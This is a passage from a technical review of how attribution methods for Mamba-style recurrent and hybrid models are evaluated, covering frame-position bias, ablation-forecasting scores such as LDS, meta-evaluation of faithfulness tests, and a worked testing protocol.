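The choice between masking and pruning can also reverse a conclusion. When Trędowicz and colleagues weakened READ's correction for disagreement between blocks and channels on SSv2, the joint score improved by 6.4 standard errors under masking and worsened by 4.1 under pruning. A researcher who used only one protocol would have been confident in either result. MambaLIFT's advantage over MambaLRP similarly depended on what replaced the pixels.

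### A preference for the first frame

VideoMamba's backward scan starts with the last frame and ends with the first, just before the class token that the classifier reads. Frame 0 is therefore the most recently written frame when the model reads out the state, and its trace has decayed least. Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often each method gave frame 0 the highest score of all, using 300 clips per dataset:

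| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | 6.2% | 89.3% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 6.7% |
| Kinetics-400 | 6.2% | 86.7% | 14.7% | 67.0% | 28.0% |
| COIN | 3.1% | 71.7% | 9.0% | 12.7% | 3.7% |

They then ran the methods on 40 clips of pure noise, where no frame contains more evidence than another. On the SSv2 model, the correlation between a frame's number and its score was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so scores tended to fall from the first frame to the last. For READ it was 0.07, about the same as for random scores. On the Kinetics-400 model, the correlation was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

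Trędowicz and colleagues treat the preference for frame 0 as a bias that the other methods inherit from the scan order. The pattern also appears on noise clips, so it doesn't need any content, but it may not be an error. The model still computes an output from noise, and frame 0 is still the last frame to enter the state. If the model relies most on its most recent input, a faithful attribution should show the same slope on noise. Mamba's sensitivity to the last few pixels in Wang and colleagues' image experiment makes this a serious possibility.

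READ's low rates can't settle the question either, because READ partly corrects for position. It estimates how much could reach the readout from each frame, whatever the frame contains, and divides the frame's score by the square root of that amount. If frame 0 has more influence because of its position, this division removes part of a real effect. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute most of READ's advantage on noise to the direction it uses for the class. When they replaced that direction with a simpler one and kept everything else, the correlation on the SSv2 model fell from 0.07 to −0.30. The choice of direction therefore affects the result, but this test doesn't show which correlation is closer to the model's behaviour.

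On Kinetics-400, MambaLRP ranks frame 0 first in two thirds of the clips, yet its temporal faithfulness score comes within 0.005 of READ's. If frame 0 were usually unimportant, we might expect MambaLRP to have a lower score. Testing a control that always ranks the frames in the order 0, 1, 2 and so on would be more informative. A good score for this control would be evidence that the model itself gives more weight to frame 0.

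An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the content constant. It would repeat one frame from a clip 16 times, replace the copy at one position with a frame from another clip, and record the drop in the predicted class's score. Repeating this for each position and for many clips would give the average drop at each position, which could then be compared with the attribution scores for the repeated frame.

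Suppose replacing frame 0 lowers the class score by 3.0, and replacing any one of the other 15 frames lowers it by 0.2. Those 15 smaller drops also add up to 3.0, so an attribution that gives frame 0 half the credit is correct, and one that spreads credit evenly understates how much the model relies on frame 0. If every drop is about 0.4 instead, the even attribution is correct.

A frozen picture is an unusual input for a video model, so the experimenter should also replace single frames in ordinary clips and average the drops at each position. Cutting the links from each frame to the class token would help too, because it leaves that layer's gates unchanged. If the attribution scores match the results of cutting links but not those of replacing frames, they may correctly describe how much each frame contributed in the original run, but they shouldn't be used to predict what happens when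 a frame changes.

### Forecasting ablations

A stricter test checks whether the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of tokens. The researcher computes the scores first, then removes sets that were not used to compute them. This tests every score, including the low ones, and covers sets of tokens as well as single tokens.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used this test on AT2, their attribution method for transformers. They divided the input into sources, such as sentences or tokens, and represented each ablation as a vector $v$, where $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is kept and 0 if it is removed. The forecast for an ablation is the sum of the kept sources' scores, $\sum_j v_j \phi_j$. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these sums and the model's probabilities of producing the original response.

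The LDS can be high even when the scores are badly wrong about one token, as the earlier A R B example shows. Over all eight ways to keep or remove the three tokens, the fixed-gate scores of 1, 0 and 1 have an LDS of 0.88, and the Shapley scores of 2.5, −1.5 and 1 have an LDS of 0.91. Both values are high, although the fixed-gate scores give R a score of 0 and removing R changes the output most. A high LDS shows that the scores put most ablations in roughly the right order, so the largest individual errors need to be checked separately.

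AT2 learns to make these forecasts from attention weights. It gives every attention head one coefficient, and a source's score is the sum of the attention it receives from each head, weighted by these coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the coefficients using 2,000 training examples and 32 random ablations of each, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a single run.

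In tests on new examples from six datasets with three language models, AT2 did better than both gradients and a plain average of the attention weights. It was about as good as fitting a separate linear model to each text, which takes dozens of ablations per text. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked nearly as well as coefficients trained on the task itself, so what the method learned about the model carried over to other texts.

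But Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sources the same way in the held-out ablations as in the training ones, by masking them in every attention layer. The results therefore don't show whether the scores would predict the effect of deleting or rewriting the text. AT2 also has trouble with the changed-output check because the model computes its attention weights before it picks a word. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely next words, AT2 gives the same scores for either one.

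*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also learns scores from interventions, but for parts of the model, such as attention heads and neurons. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring parts at their normal values, and moves the other parts towards the values they have on a second prompt with a different answer. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, training produces a single ordering that should work for both small and large sets of parts.

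Arora and colleagues point out that their method isn't subject to the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it optimises a chosen task directly and produces an ordering rather than complete scores. Their method scored 5.6 on average on the hidden test set of a public benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

The benchmark's main measure is how strongly the model still prefers the original answer when only the selected parts keep their values. It is scaled so that the intact model gets 1, and averaged over sets of different sizes. An average of 5.6 means that the model often prefers the answer far more strongly with only the selected parts than it does when intact. That is a good result for finding parts that promote an answer, but a faithful forecast would have to predict the size of the effect. Arora and colleagues note that the measure has no upper limit, and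 add another that rewards small sets for preserving the correct choice.

### What a recurrent version would need

AT2 ablates a token by masking attention to it, which doesn't remove the token from a recurrent model. In a hybrid, the token's contribution to every recurrent state would remain, and a pure Mamba model has no attention to mask. The experimenter has to choose one of the other kinds of removal, and the scores will then predict the effects of only that kind.

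The features also have to change. One candidate is the fixed-gate contribution of token $j$ in each head, $w_{\ell h}(j)$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. This would still give R a score of zero. A second feature, $e_{\ell h}(j)$, could measure how much the token's gate removed from what earlier tokens would have contributed to the output. The score would be

$$\phi_j = \sum_{\ell,h}\big(\theta_{\ell h}\,w_{\ell h}(j) + \eta_{\ell h}\,e_{\ell h}(j)\big)$$

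with the coefficients $\theta$ and $\eta$ learned from ablations. In the A R B example, R has $w = 0$ and $e = 3$. With $\theta = 1$ and $\eta = -1$, the formula gives A, R and B scores of 1, −3 and 1, which are exactly their deletion effects. A hybrid would need ordinary attention weights as a third set of features.

Even with the right features, a sum of separate scores cannot describe overwriting, such as when two tokens store the same value under the same key. Fitting a linear model to many ablations of a single text shows how well any set of separate scores could do on that text. If this fit is also poor, part of the problem is the use of separate scores, and the researcher may need scores for pairs or groups of tokens.

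To count as information about the text, the learned scores must also beat a forecast based only on each token's distance from the end.

Matryoshka attribution would need fewer changes, because it replaces values inside the model without changing the text's length. The parts could be each token's write and gate in each layer. The two prompts would have to match position by position, so that the token at position 40 plays the same role in both. Because the method learns one ordering for a whole set of prompts, it suits templates such as "The keys to the cabinet" better than a single long document.

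### Testing the tests

Attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Researchers use faithfulness tests to choose between methods, but these tests also give conflicting results. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) notes that changing the size of the covered patches, or what covers them, can change the outcome significantly.

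Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, object that many evaluations treat the test as the ground truth. Such an evaluation measures how similar the attribution method is to the test. The same circularity favours occlusion in erasure tests.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, study how to identify which of these tests are reliable when no correct explanation is available. Even when we don't know the right scores, we often know how a test's result should change if we alter the scores or the model in a known way.

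The result should stay about the same after a harmless change, such as recomputing the scores with a slightly different number of integration steps or repeating the test with another random sample of replacement words. If the ranking of methods changes, the differences between them were too small for the test to measure.

Damaging an attribution's scores should make its test result worse. The simplest way to damage them is to shuffle them among the tokens. *Evaluate with the Inverse* describes earlier work that used random explanations as a reference point in this way. But shuffling also destroys any preference for recent tokens, so a test on a recurrent model could pass this check just by rewarding recency. Swapping scores between texts of the same length, with each score kept at its position, avoids this problem. The swapped scores have the same average pattern over positions but belong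 to the wrong text. If a test doesn't separate them from the real scores, it can't show whether an attribution is right about a particular text.

By these standards, the randomisation check fails as a way of ranking methods, since adding noise to the scores improves the result. READ's two protocols don't fail outright, but they give conflicting results on whether one correction helps, so at least one of them measures something other than what the researcher intended. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* makes some disagreements easier to interpret by plotting results against the amount of information each method is expected to retain. A single number can hide the difference between methods that find a few nearly sufficient tokens and methods that find a wide range of tokens that all have some effect.

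A test could pass these checks, being stable and reacting to shuffled scores, and still rank the wrong method first for every text. Networks designed so that the correct attributions are known can expose such errors, as AttributionLab did for insertion and deletion tests. For recurrent models, the designed network should include gates that affect its output.

### A worked protocol for a hybrid model

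Suppose a researcher wants to know whether to trust an attribution method's sentence scores for the smallest Olmicro model, a 275-million-parameter hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention layers. The sizes and thresholds below are illustrative, but the researcher should choose the actual values before seeing any results.

The researcher first states the claim to be tested. In this example, each input is a document of 20 sentences followed by a question, and the claim is that the scores predict how the model's preference for its own answer changes when the researcher replaces some of the sentences with others. The output $F$ is the log-probability of the model's answer minus that of a plausible alternative from the same document. The researcher includes questions that the model gets wrong, because the attribution has to explain those answers too.

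If the scores are supposed to show how much of the final state came from each sentence's writes, the experiment should instead block those writes and freeze the later gates.

In the main removal operation, the researcher replaces a sentence with one from an unrelated document that has the same number of tokens, so every other sentence stays in place. The researcher averages the results over five replacements because each replacement has its own effect on the state. In the second operation, the model skips the sentence. Every recurrent layer leaves its state unchanged at the skipped positions, the convolutions receive zeros from them, and the attention layers cannot attend to them.

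Before making any forecasts, the researcher runs the quick checks on 50 documents. Once the average score for each position is subtracted, the scores should change when the model's weights are randomized or when the target is replaced with an unrelated word. On documents made of random sentences, the researcher plots the average score at each position next to the average effect of replacing a sentence there. A slope in the scores is a problem only if the effects don't have a similar slope.

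The main test uses 200 other documents. For each one, the researcher draws 64 random sets of sentences to remove. Half of the sets contain one to four sentences, because removing half of a document at a time, as AT2 does on average, can take the model a long way from the original text. The researcher computes the LDS of the attribution and of three controls:

1. Random scores.
2. Scores that depend only on how close a sentence is to the end.
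3. The method's own average score at each position, taken from the other documents.

The third control is the hardest to beat because it keeps all of the method's information about position but none about the document. A separate linear fit to another 256 ablations per document shows roughly how well any sentence scores could do. This brings the number of ablations to 320 for each of 200 documents, or 64,000 in all, about as many as AT2 used for training. Running each ablation with five different replacements takes 320,000 runs, which is feasible for a model this small.

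When only one sentence supports the answer to a question, removing it may change the output so much that an attribution gets a high LDS just by identifying that sentence. The researcher therefore also computes the LDS using only the ablations that leave the sentence in place.

These results would count against the attribution:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| With position averages subtracted, the scores hardly change under random weights | The scores depend little on what the model learned |
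| The LDS is no better than that of the position averages | The scores add nothing about the particular document |
| The LDS falls to the level of the controls when the supporting sentence stays | The method finds the main sentence, but its other scores are uninformative |
| Sentences with clearly positive scores often raise $F$ when replaced | The signs are wrong for this claim |
| The scores predict replacements but not skipped sentences | The claim holds for replacements only |
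| The linear fit does much better | More accurate sentence scores exist |

Suppose the linear fit reaches an LDS of 0.80, the attribution 0.55 and the position averages 0.50, and the 95% interval for the difference between the attribution and the position averages is −0.02 to 0.12. The researcher should not rely on the attribution scores to choose between sentences, because the method's average pattern over positions predicts the ablations about as well. An LDS of 0.55 might still look respectable in a paper that compared it only with random scores. The linear fit's LDS of 0.80 also shows that the model is not too complicated for sentence scores to work.
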